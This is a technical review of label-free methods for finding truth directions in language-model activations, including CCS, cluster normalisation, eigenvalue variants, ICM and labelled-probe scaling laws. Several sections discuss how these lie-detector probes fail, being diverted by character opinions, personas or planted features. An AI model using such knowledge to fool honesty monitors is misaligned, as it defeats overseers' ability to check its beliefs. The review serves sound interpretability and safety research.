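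One of their datasets, EntailmentBank, has school-level science questions with supporting facts. For example, one text contains a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, then the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, and finally a statement that the answer "June" is correct or incorrect. The other dataset, SNLI, has descriptions of pictures followed by claims about them. The researchers fitted probes either on texts without the premises or on texts with the premises affirmed.

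Their label-free method, contrast-consistent reflection (CCR), looks for a plane in which the two activations of a pair are mirror images of each other. Let $w$ be a unit vector perpendicular to the plane, and let $a = w^\top x^+$ and $b = w^\top x^-$ be the positions of the two texts along it. Reflecting $x^-$ gives $x^- - 2bw$, and the squared distance from there to $x^+$ is

$$\lVert x^+ - x^- + 2bw \rVert^2 = \lVert x^+ - x^- \rVert^2 + 4b(a-b) + 4b^2 = \lVert x^+ - x^- \rVert^2 + 4ab$$

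Only the last term depends on $w$, so minimising the squared distance makes $ab$ as negative as possible, which puts the two texts far from the plane on opposite sides. The loss of Fry and colleagues does the same when $\lambda$ is one half. Schouten and colleagues minimise the distance rather than its square, which gives outlying pairs less weight. CCR is therefore biased towards directions with high variance, as CCS is.

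The table gives accuracy in per cent at each method's best layer. The ceiling shares are calculated on the assumption that right and wrong answers were equally common.

| Dataset and fitting texts | 7B: CCR | 7B: logistic regression | 7B: ceiling share | 13B: CCR | 13B: logistic regression | 13B: ceiling share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, no premises | 63 | 93 | 30% | 94 | 93 | 102% |
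| EntailmentBank, with premises | 87 | 96 | 80% | 92 | 98 | 88% |
| SNLI, no premises | 63 | 84 | 38% | 78 | 93 | 65% |
| SNLI, with premises | 88 | 94 | 86% | 94 | 98 | 92% |

The share is higher for the larger model in all four rows. In the first row, the labelled probe had the same accuracy on both models, so CCR's 31-point gain in accuracy came entirely from finding more of the information that the labelled probe could already read. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that truth became more prominent in the larger Llama 2 models.

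This comparison covers only one pair of models. The best layer was chosen using labels, and the 13B model has more layers to choose from. The 7B result also depends on the method, since CCS scored 71% and CCR scored 63%. On the SNLI texts without premises, CCR at layer 20 of the 13B model was right only 12% of the time. With the opposite sign, it would have been right 88% of the time, ten points more than the best layer in the table. The sign may have come out wrong because a claim about an unseen picture has no settled truth value.

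Schouten and colleagues also avoided texts about specific people to reduce the risk of finding those people's beliefs. The higher shares at 13B therefore come from a test in which characters' beliefs had little chance to interfere.

The larger model was not consistently better at ignoring irrelevant context. The researchers measured how far a probe's output moved when they put a premise made of random letters before a statement, and divided this by how far it moved with a relevant premise. A ratio of 1 means that both premises had the same effect. For logistic regression fitted without premises, the ratio rose from 1.04 at 7B to 1.80 at 13B on EntailmentBank but fell from 0.99 to 0.53 on SNLI, so the larger model seemed worse on the first dataset and better on the second. Fitting the probes on texts with premises lowered most of these errors.

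They also compared what happened when a text called a premise correct or incorrect. A probe could follow that assertion or the model's own evaluation of the premise. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, instruction tuning shifted the probes towards the assertion. The researchers suggest that an instruction-tuned model is more likely to represent earlier statements as true even when they conflict with its own evaluation. In the T5-11B experiments, by contrast, instruction tuning had made label-free probes harder to divert with Alice's opinion. Both results can hold, since Alice's opinion came from one person in the text, while the premises came from the text itself. But they make it hard to say in general that instruction tuning brings a probe closer to the truth.

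### A belief can be readable without being salient

The studies of false beliefs measured how accurately a labelled probe can read a character's belief, but a label-free method may depend on something else, such as the variance along a direction. Suppose that, along one direction, the paired differences equal $+m$ or $-m$ depending on the character's belief, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A labelled probe that reads this direction has an accuracy of $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the variance along the direction is $m^2 + \sigma^2$. The accuracy depends only on the ratio $m/\sigma$, so doubling both $m$ and $\sigma$ leaves it unchanged but quadruples the variance.

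| Feature (invented numbers) | $m$ | $\sigma$ | Labelled accuracy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 3 | 3 | 84% | 18 |
| Character's belief, faint | 1 | 0.5 | 98% | 1.25 |
| Character's belief, prominent | 6 | 3 | 98% | 45 |

When the competing belief is faint, the principal component finds truth, even though the belief is easier to read with labels. When the belief is prominent, the principal component finds the belief instead. A labelled probe scores 98% on the belief in both cases, so we can't use its accuracy to tell them apart. The variant of CRC that looks for two tight groups ignores scale and would pick the belief in both cases, so making the belief easier to read could directly increase the risk that this method finds it instead of truth.

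This suggests that the growth of characters' beliefs with model size in the Pythia and Llama 2 results may be fairly harmless on such stories. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to $m/\sigma$ of about 0.25, and 80% to about 0.84. Truth was readable with at least 95% accuracy, which corresponds to at least about 1.64. If the noise were the same along both directions, the variance would be $1.06\sigma^2$ for the belief at 60%, $1.71\sigma^2$ at 80%, and at least $3.7\sigma^2$ for truth, so truth would still have the larger variance. However, the studies didn't measure the noise, and a prompt that states a character's opinion outright could make $m$ much larger for that belief.

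*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a 2026 study of Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, also found separate directions for truth and for other people's beliefs. It trained one probe on plain true and false statements and another to separate what people of a past era believed from what they thought false. The two probes were nearly perpendicular, but the angle between them doesn't show which direction has more variance, so it doesn't show which one a principal component would follow.

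The false-belief stories would allow a direct test, because "The pitcher contains almond milk" and "The pitcher contains oat milk" already form a contrast pair. A researcher could fit CCS to such pairs at every size of Llama 2, then score it against both the truth and Noor's belief. If the first statement in each pair always named the milk that came later in the story, it would always be true, and mean subtraction would remove truth from the data, leaving only Noor's belief to find. Randomizing the order of the statements within each pair would avoid this and requires no labels.

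## 2024 and 2025: changes to the method meant to remove competing features

Farquhar and colleagues had shown that label-free probes can find a random word or a character's stated opinion instead of truth. Other researchers used the same kinds of prompt to test repairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* removes competing features before fitting the probe. Schouten and Bloem change CCS to return a ranked list of features, in which truth might come second or third. These repairs would be most valuable if larger models have more competing features, but the largest model used to test them has about 8 billion parameters.

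### Cluster normalisation, step by step

Ordinary CCS subtracts one average from all the "Yes" texts and another from all the "No" texts. Cluster normalisation sorts the questions into groups first and uses separate averages for each group:

1. Run the model on both texts of every contrast pair and store the activations.
2. Average the two activations of each pair.
3. Group the pairs by these averages. The researchers used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points and works out the number of groups itself.
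4. Within each group, subtract the mean of the "Yes" texts from the "Yes" texts and the mean of the "No" texts from the "No" texts, and rescale each half.
5. Fit CCS or the principal-component method to the result.

The second step is meant to protect truth. In the formula for the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts, a text's activation was

$$\phi = c_i + w_i d + \ell a + \ell s_i t + \ell w_i e$$

where $w_i$ marks the random word, $s_i$ the right answer and $\ell$ the candidate answer. Since $\ell$ is $+1$ for one text of a pair and $-1$ for the other, the average of the two is $c_i + w_i d$. It contains the random word but not truth, so the groups can form around "Banana" and "Shed" but not around the right answers. Inside the "Banana" group, $w_i$ is always $+1$. The troublesome term $\ell w_i e$ is then the same for every text with the same candidate answer, and subtracting the group's mean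 removes it.

In the following invented example, the answer-word direction $a$ has length 5, the truth direction $t$ has length 1 and the combined direction $e$ has length 3. Each triple gives the differences between a pair's two texts along $a$, $t$ and $e$, without rescaling.

| Review | Random word | Raw difference | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Banana | (10, 2, 6) | (0, 2, 6) | (0, 2, 0) |
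| Bad | Banana | (10, −2, 6) | (0, −2, 6) | (0, −2, 0) |
| Good | Shed | (10, 2, −6) | (0, 2, −6) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Bad | Shed | (10, −2, −6) | (0, −2, −6) | (0, −2, 0) |

After ordinary normalisation, the variance is 36 along $e$ and 4 along $t$, so the principal component sorts the reviews by random word. Cluster normalisation leaves only the variance along the truth direction $t$. Replacing "Banana" and "Shed" with the stated opinions "Alice thinks it is positive" and "Alice thinks it is negative" gives the same result.

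### Results on models of up to 8 billion parameters

The main tests used Mistral-7B. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Labelled ceiling | CCS: ordinary | CCS: cluster | Principal component: ordinary | Principal component: cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with a random word | 94 | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 |
| Film reviews with Alice's stated opinion | 85 | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 |
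| True and false claims, nothing planted | 81 | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 |

With random words, the ceiling share of CCS rises from 7% to 61%, and with Alice's opinion it rises from 17% to 77%. The researchers applied only ordinary normalisation to the test questions, because a useful direction should also work on questions outside the original groups. The gains therefore come from better directions rather than cleaner test data.

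The reason CCS improved so much in the test with Alice is less clear, since few of its runs on Mistral-7B had followed her opinion even without cluster normalisation. Judging by the invented example, the principal component should have benefited most, but it gained only one point. Across all the models, cluster normalisation also tended to help when the prompt left out Alice's opinion. It may remove other differences between the reviews that nobody added on purpose, or CCS may benefit from having each cluster rescaled separately.

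The other models were Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3. Cluster normalisation usually helped on these too, more with random words than with a stated opinion. On Phi-2 it made the results with Alice's opinion worse, and the researchers suggest this may be because Phi-2 is generally less capable. The six models come from five developers and most are of similar size, so the results can't show a trend with model size. Canavan and colleagues later tried cluster normalisation on part of their own test data and still concluded that no existing method handles their challenges reliably.

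### Which features the groups can remove

The method assumes that the average of a pair's activations contains no information about the right answer. The researchers list this assumption as a possible limitation but say it seems to hold in practice. It may not hold for film reviews. Both texts of a pair contain the same review, so if the model represents the review's sentiment while processing it, both activations contain a term $s_i v$, and the average becomes $c_i + s_i v + w_i d$. If $v$ is much longer than $d$, the groups will separate good reviews from bad ones. "Positive" is then the right answer throughout one group and the wrong answer throughout the other, so subtracting the means removes truth, just as it was meant to remove the random word.

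Cluster normalisation has no criterion for truth. It removes the most prominent feature shared by the two texts in a contrast pair, and it works when that feature is the distractor. A larger model might represent sentiment more clearly. When sentiment is the answer, that would help a labelled probe but could make cluster normalisation more likely to remove it.

A second difficulty is that Alice's opinions in these tests were random. If she instead judged 80% of the reviews correctly, 80% of those she called "positive" would be good. Then $s_i$ would average 0.6 in that group, and subtracting the group's mean would leave $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of the variance along $t$. If she were right 95% of the time, 19% would remain, and if she were always right, none would. Real people's opinions on most questions are much closer to these cases than to random ones.

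Opinions that the prompt only implies are harder still. In the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice, she answers correctly unless the right answer is "company". Let $k_i$ be $-1$ for texts about companies and $+1$ for others, so that her answer is $k_i s_i$. If $u$ is the direction for her answer, the paired differences are

$$2 s_i t + 2 k_i s_i u = 2 s_i (t + k_i u)$$

The groups might well separate companies from everything else. But $s_i$ still averages zero within each group, so subtracting the group means removes neither $t$ nor $u$. If her implied opinion was more prominent than truth before the repair, it will still be more prominent afterwards. The exception is if the model works out her answer before it reads the candidate answer, because the groups could then form around her answer.

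The experiments couldn't confirm or refute this, because the implied opinion hadn't diverted the probes on Mistral-7B even before the change to the method. The researchers found that the opinion wasn't salient in the model's activations, and they think the most likely reason is the model's size, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters.

The small models did infer Alice's opinion, though. When the prompt included her bias, Mistral-7B's own accuracy on company questions fell from 96% to 39%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 97% to 17%. Part of this drop was a general loss of accuracy, as accuracy on the other questions also fell, to 62% and 53%. But with two choices, an accuracy of 17% means that Llama-3-8B usually gave the answer Alice would give. An implied opinion can thus control a model's output without being prominent in the layer that the probe reads. If Chinchilla differs because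 of its size, the difference must be in how prominently it represents the opinion, since the small models can also infer it.

### CCS as an eigenvalue problem

Schouten and Bloem took a different approach, which was to find all the features on which the two halves of a pair disagree and rank them. Let $X^+$ and $X^-$ be the matrices of mean-centred activations for the two halves, with one row per question, and define

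$$C = X^+ + X^-, \qquad D = X^+ - X^-$$

A feature with the same value in both texts of a pair doubles in $C$ and cancels in $D$. A feature with opposite values cancels in $C$ and doubles in $D$. For a direction $w$ of unit length, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the positions of the two texts of pair $i$ along it. The first version of the method looks for the directions in which $D$ varies most in excess of the original texts:

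$$\sum_i \left[(a_i - b_i)^2 - a_i^2 - b_i^2\right] = -2\sum_i a_i b_i$$

This equals $w^\top A w$ with $A = -(X^{+\top}X^- + X^{-\top}X^+)$, so the solutions are the eigenvectors of $A$, and each eigenvalue is the value of the sum for its eigenvector. An eigenvalue is large and positive if the two texts of a pair tend to lie far apart on opposite sides of zero, near zero if their positions are unrelated, and negative if they tend to lie on the same side. Starting from $C$ gives the same eigenvectors in reverse order. Keeping only the covariance term of VINC-S gives this objective.

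The second version takes a ratio instead of a difference:

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i^2 + b_i^2)}$$

The ratio ranges from 0, when the two texts always have the same position, to 2, when their positions are exactly opposite. Stretching a direction changes the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio removes the bias toward high-variance directions that the confidence term introduces in CCS.

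If the direction $d$ for the random word alone has length 2, the four film reviews from the earlier example show how the two versions handle a competing feature.

| Direction | Length | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word combined with answer word ($e$) | 3 | 72 | 2 |
| Truth ($t$) | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Random word alone ($d$) | 2 | −32 | 0 |

The first version still ranks the random word first and truth second. The second version gives the same score to both directions and to every mixture of them. Wide activations make this worse, as they do for CCS, because many meaningless directions then also score exactly 2 on the training pairs. For models with wide activations, the second version needs many more pairs or some way to compress the activations first.

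### What the eigenvectors found in Llama-2-7B

As with VINC-S, neither version depends on random starting weights. Schouten and Bloem tested both on nine datasets, reading activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B either at the answer or at the full stop after it. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the 18 combinations of dataset and position, with CCS run from 30 random starts.

| Dataset and token | CCS: lowest, median, highest | Principal component | First version | Second version |
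|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements, full stop | 98, 98, 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 92, 93, 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48, 93, 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI, answer | 49, 86, 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA, answer | 51, 55, 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |

In the first two rows, the first principal component is near chance, while the eigenvectors are almost perfect. The second principal component captured truth in both cases, with accuracies of 97% and 92%. This is probably because principal components are selected for overall variance, whereas the directions from both eigenvalue methods are selected only for opposition within pairs. Changing the method can raise accuracy by 40 points or more on the same activations, which is a good reason to use the same label-free method when comparing model sizes.

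On EntailmentBank and SNLI, the new methods give repeatable results that are better than the worst CCS runs but worse than the median CCS run.

The eigenvalues are perhaps more useful than the accuracy. If the contrast pairs isolate a single feature, the first eigenvalue should stand out from the rest, as it did for Amazon reviews. Where CCS varied between runs, the eigenvalues were consistently more even. A researcher with no labels could treat even eigenvalues as a warning that the pairs differ in more than one way.

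On COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out. Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions with the most extreme scores to find out what the first direction represented. In one, a host serves dinner, and the options for what happened next are that his guests were gracious or that they went hungry. The direction seemed to represent whether the chosen option described something bad. The second direction predicted the right answers with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs.

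This was the closest anyone had come to Burns's plan of listing the candidates and then choosing among them. But identifying the second direction as truth required labels. Reading the extreme examples was enough to recognise sentiment, because people can easily tell good events from bad ones. Reading examples would help much less in distinguishing truth from an expert's mistaken opinion on questions that nobody can answer.

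The list may also lack a direction for truth, because the eigenvectors must be perpendicular and account for separate parts of the opposition within pairs. Suppose that truth and popular opinion have perpendicular directions $t$ and $u$ of equal length and agree on 90% of balanced questions. The first two eigenvectors then lie along $t + u$ and $t - u$, with eigenvalues in the ratio 9 to 1. The first gives a score of zero to every question on which truth and popular opinion disagree, and the second gives zero to every question on which they agree. Adding the two recovers the truth direction and subtracting them recovers popular opinion, but the eigenvalues do not indicate that a researcher should combine them.

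This study used only Llama-2-7B, so it offers no evidence about the effect of model size. The closest evidence is the earlier comparison of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B using contrast-consistent reflection. That method has almost the same objective as the first version, and its ceiling share was higher on the larger model.

### Harmful and safe statements in 16 models

A third study, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2026), covers many more models but tests whether a probe separates safe statements from harmful ones, rather than factually true statements from false ones. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal wrote pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Men should not show vulnerability" and "Men can show vulnerability and be respected". They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement, trained an ordinary CCS probe on the resulting texts, and checked whether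 it rated safe statements as true and harmful ones as false. They contributed measurements and did not change the probe, so competing features can mislead it as easily as before.

Besides accuracy, they measured whether the probe's outputs are coherent. Write $p(S^+)$ and $p(S^-)$ for its outputs on the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $p(H^+)$ and $p(H^-)$ for the harmful one. Their contradiction index is

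$$p(S^+)\,p(H^+) + p(S^-)\,p(H^-)$$

which is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Outputs of 0.92 and 0.08 for the safe statement and 0.11 and 0.89 for the harmful one give 0.17. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything gets 0.5. In the larger models, the median index for layers with at least 75% accuracy was 0.41, so even fairly accurate probes were not much more coherent than an uninformative one. A second measure checks whether accepting one statement goes with rejecting the other. Both measures changed far more when a meaningless string replaced the word "not" than when the researchers switched between types of statement pair, which suggests that the probes responded to meaning.

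The models range from 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Sadiekh and colleagues call those below 2 billion small and the rest large, and report what share of all layers reached a given accuracy:

| Group | Models | Layers with at least 62.5% accuracy | Layers with at least 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | DeBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and BERT-based models | 19% | 1.6% |
| Large | Llama 3 8B and Gemma models of 2B and 9B, with tuned versions | 52.4% | 28% |

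The researchers conclude that larger models separate the two kinds of statement better, and the gap is wide. But the large models are also newer and all decoder-only, while most of the small ones have an encoder. Four of the seven large models had instruction or safety tuning, which the researchers say improves the scores. They also trained no probe with labels, so the gap may only mean that larger models encode harmfulness more clearly, and that label-free methods find the same share of it as they do in smaller models.

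Their comparison of designs found that the median accuracy of encoders and decoders differed by less than one point. This does not rule out the decoder-only design as a cause of the poor results of 2023. Judging by their numbers of layers, the comparison included only small models, and most of their layers separated the statements poorly whatever the design.

A perfect score on this test would not show that a probe had found truth. Whether a statement is harmful is partly a matter of values, and a feature for "this is offensive" or "a polite person would agree" would separate the pairs as well as a truth feature would. In a study of factual questions, these would count as competing features. If label-free probes are picking them up, a rise in score with model size would be a concern, because it would mean the probes find them more easily in larger models. The two Gemma sizes would allow a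 fairer comparison, since they share a design and a developer and each has a base and an instruction-tuned version, but the published averages combine their results with those of the Llama models.

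## 2025 and 2026: results on current decoder-only models, with and without labels

The repairs to CCS all still looked for a direction in the model's activations, but Collin Burns later worked on a label-free method that doesn't, called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label a dataset by itself and then trained the model on those labels. ICM did far better than CCS on current decoder-only models, so a low CCS score on such a model doesn't mean the model lacks the information.

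### Searching over labels instead of directions

ICM works with claims such as "San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rainfall than Boston". Each claim comes with the question it answers and ends with the words "I think this Claim is", followed by a label, "True" or "False". A labelled dataset $D$, with claims $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, gets the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\bigr) - I(D)$$

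Here $P$ is the probability that the pretrained model gives to label $y_i$ when the prompt contains all the other labelled claims as examples. Wen and colleagues call the sum mutual predictability, which is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model can infer from the examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same maths problem "True". The weight $\alpha$, which they initially set to 50, balances the two terms.

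With 2,560 claims there are $2^{2560}$ possible sets of labels, so ICM builds up a good one step by step:

1. Give random labels to eight claims.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds more probable, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, switch to the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls, keep the change only with a certain probability, which is smaller for larger falls and shrinks as the search goes on.

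This takes two to four steps per claim on average. The final labels then serve as prompt examples or fine-tuning data.

ICM uses only the model's next-word probabilities, not its activations, so a good ICM result doesn't show that truth has high variance in any layer. "Salience" here has the slightly different meaning of how readily the model continues a labelling that follows the concept.

ICM avoids the sign ambiguity of CCS because its labels are words. Swapping every "True" and "False" changes ICM's score, since a pretrained model already associates these words with correct and incorrect claims. Wen and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA by making all eight starting labels wrong. Accuracy fell only moderately because later steps corrected many early errors.

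### CCS and ICM on the same benchmarks

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on the reference labels. For Alpaca, each of these labels is the judgement of one human annotator.

| Dataset | Question | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuned on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
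| TruthfulQA | Is this answer true or a misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | Is response A more helpful and harmless than B? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The ICM scores come from base models, Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two datasets. Wen and colleagues don't say which models they ran CCS on, but presumably they used the same ones. They chose the best layer and the better orientation for each CCS probe, which requires labels, and CCS still scored 10 to 28 points lower than ICM.

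Part of that gap comes from the classifiers rather than from how well each method finds truth. ICM's final classifier is a whole language model trained on thousands of examples, while CCS uses one direction in a frozen model. A fairer test would fit a linear probe to ICM's labels, or fine-tune a model on CCS's labels. We also can't calculate the ceiling share without a labelled linear probe on the same activations. With the fine-tuned model as the ceiling instead, CCS's share is 60% on GSM8K and 31% on TruthfulQA. The true shares are probably higher, because a linear probe would probably score lower than a fine-tuned model.

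The TruthfulQA figure may overstate how well CCS works, though. Wen and colleagues describe an untrained accuracy of 60% on this dataset as close to guessing. If guessing does give 60%, the CCS score of 63.0% is only 3 percentage points better than guessing.

ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA is evidence that it doesn't just find popular opinion, since the dataset's questions invite misconceptions. The model also wasn't imitating human annotators when it judged which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. The annotators were right 60% of the time, while ICM reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for training on correct labels.

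The errors in ICM's labels are not random. Wen and colleagues made other sets of equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors, and models prompted with these did substantially worse. They suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes also follow a pattern, which would make them harder to notice than scattered ones.

### Does ICM improve with model size?

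Wen and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama on TruthfulQA. ICM, which is given no labels, did moderately worse than training on correct labels on the 8B model and about equally well on the 70B model. Both are base models from the same family, so this is a fairly clean comparison of model sizes.

The result was different in their other comparison, which used reward models (models that score a chatbot's responses) trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained these with a variant of ICM that measures mutual predictability by fine-tuning instead of prompting. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, average accuracy was 0.63 for Haiku and 0.74 for Sonnet with 512 unlabelled pairs of responses, and 0.69 for Haiku and 0.79 for Sonnet with 5,000 pairs.

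But human labels helped Sonnet more than they helped Haiku. With thousands of human labels, ICM was slightly better than human supervision on Haiku and worse on Sonnet. The difference was largest on two hard parts of the test, where most of the reward models were close to chance but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66. The stronger model could apparently learn something there that ICM did not bring out. Haiku and Sonnet differ in generation as well as in size, so this may not be an effect of size. Still, the label-free score rose while falling behind the score with labels, so the rise in accuracy is misleading on its own.

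### When another concept is more salient

Wen and colleagues designed a task on which ICM should fail, based on an imagined person who likes only poems about the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentions the word "sun", counted that one as better, and asked Llama 70B which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. A probe trained with labels would surely have solved the task, since it only has to detect a word. So ICM can miss information that is easy to read, as the label-free probes on T5-11B seemed to do with topics.

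Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many features satisfy the consistency rules. It does rule out meaningless labellings, because a model can't predict one random label from the others.

It probably doesn't rule out a character's opinions, though Wen and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose a dataset has 50 questions, each with two opposite claims, and that Alice's opinion on every question appears in the prompt. To use invented numbers, let the model predict each true label with probability 0.9 and each label that follows Alice's opinion with probability 0.99. Then

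$$100 \ln 0.9 \approx -10.5, \qquad 100 \ln 0.99 \approx -1.0$$

and ICM's score favours Alice. The consistency term can't change this, because Alice also accepts exactly one claim of each pair.

Canavan and colleagues ran similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They left out ICM but included bootstrapped prompting, a related method that needs less compute. The model labels examples, its labels go into the next prompt, and it labels the examples again, over several rounds. Earlier work had found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's.

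Their most natural test, which has no planted feature, uses LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning, and each prompt is a question about one or the other. With prompts about political leaning, every method's answers matched the political label better than the correctness label. With prompts about correctness, nearly every method's answers still did. An 8B model may lack the information needed to assess many politicians' claims, which would limit how well any method could match the correctness label and could explain part of the result.

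The exceptions were methods that combine the first 128 or 256 principal components instead of using only one. This suggests that the later components held some information about correctness, but these combinations were not reliable elsewhere.

In another test, the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that followed toxicity about as much as explicitness, or more. So methods that use the model's outputs can avoid following a competing feature that the probes follow, though bootstrapped prompting failed to do so on LIAR.

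Canavan and colleagues also ran a test similar to Burns's confidence test on Llama 3.1 70B, mixing maths solutions with political value statements that have no agreed truth value. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but even on a model of this size, confident scores were poor evidence that a question had an answer. For every method without labels for the task, the maths problems contributed less than 60% of the variance in the scores, where 50% would mean equal confidence on both kinds of text.

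*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) goes further by testing probes on cases where truth conflicts with three other concepts: how likely the text is, what a persona believes, and compliance. To make truth conflict with likelihood, the researchers fill the context with examples that make a false answer more probable than the true one. Many of the probes failed on false statements from personas who reject the facts.

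Data of this kind needs care with label-free methods. In the toy model of paired differences, a persona who is always wrong has $r_i = -s_i$, and the differences become $2s_i(t-u)$. A method fitted on these data would sort the questions perfectly, and choosing the better orientation would give it 100%, whether it had found truth or the persona's belief. It is more informative to fit the method on ordinary questions, where the persona is right and the method finds $t+u$, and then to keep the sign fixed. If $t$ and $u$ are perpendicular, the scores on the reversed questions are proportional to

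$$2s_i(t-u)\cdot(t+u) = 2s_i\left(|t|^2 - |u|^2\right)$$

The probe is then always right or always wrong, depending on whether truth or the persona's belief has the longer direction. Running the same test on several sizes of one model would show whether size affects which direction is longer.

### CCS on more than one size of a current model

No published study appears to have fitted CCS or CRC to several sizes of Llama 3, Qwen or Gemma and scored the probes on factual truth. The 7B and 13B Llama 2 models are still the closest to a pair that differs only in size.

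Canavan and colleagues ran one experiment on both Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, in which probes had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no label-free method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 on either model. The imbalance probably lowered their scores, since CCS could reach 0.75 on the 8B model with balanced data. A probe trained on labelled number comparisons transferred better to this task on the larger model, reaching 0.87 on the 70B model and 0.67 on the 8B.

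A proper series would also need many runs per model, because with only one, a model could look better or worse than the next size up or down by chance. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), the researchers ran CCS 100 times on the middle layer of Gemma 3, and only 70 of the probes reached 90% accuracy on generic factual questions. Even those 70 were affected by changes in the model's representations over a conversation.

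### Labelled probes improve steadily with size

The evidence for the ceiling is much better. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes with labels on 20 base models from five families, using 32 to a million labels for each. Their truth dataset contains pairs of short statements from Wikidata, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". The wrong answer in each pair is true of somebody else, so a probe can't succeed by spotting odd answers.

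They measured the error $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$. With a million labels, it fell with the number of parameters $N$, in billions, according to a power law:

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

For the seven Qwen2.5 models, $A$ is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.22. The measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. These figures are for a large probe that reads every layer and token. The error of a logistic regression on the last token of one layer, which is closer to the labelled probes used as ceilings in work on CCS, followed the same kind of law.

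The next table shows how much of the error remains as the model gets larger. The last column is calculated from the one before it.

| Family | Models | Error left after doubling the size | Error left at ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 76% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 79% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 86% | 61% |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 89% | 68% |
| Ministral 3 | 3 | 93% | 79% |

The OLMo 3 row gives little evidence about the form of the law, because it has only two points and a straight line fits any two points. The error falls with size in every family, but by very different amounts. Ten times as many parameters removes 60% of the error in one family and 21% in another, so training matters a great deal here too.

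Much of the improvement probably comes from knowledge, since a small model is unlikely to have memorised which branch of the armed forces a given person served in.

The number of labels that a probe needs tells us more about salience. Wu and Wei found that the error starts at 0.5 and approaches its floor $E(N)$ as the number of labels $D$ grows:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

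The constant $B$ is 3,400 for Qwen2.5. When each model is fitted separately, the 0.5B model needs about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its floor, and the 72B model needs 240. A more prominent feature should take fewer labels to find, so this suggests that truth is more prominent in larger models.

Truth doesn't stand out enough in the activations to make labels unnecessary, at least for this kind of probe. With 32 labels, the probes were still near chance on every Qwen2.5 model, whereas one label would be enough if truth were the most prominent direction and only its sign were unknown. These probes did not use paired differences, so label-free methods on contrast pairs might have an easier task.

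### What a rising ceiling leaves open

If a label-free method always recovered 60% of what a labelled probe gains over chance, its AUROC on Qwen2.5 would rise from 0.69 on the smallest model to 0.77 on the largest, even though truth had become no easier to find without labels. If its AUROC instead stayed at 0.69, the share of the labelled probe's gain that it recovered would fall from 60% to 43%. Results for labelled probes are consistent with both cases, and also with a label-free method that switches to finding a character's opinion at 72 billion parameters.

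Wu and Wei found that the power law also holds for five other properties, which all become easier to read in larger models. They include whether an assistant is agreeing with a user's false claim, whether a request is harmful and whether a text breaks a given rule. Some of these properties could compete with truth in an unsupervised search, so increasing model size raises the ceiling but may also strengthen the competitors.

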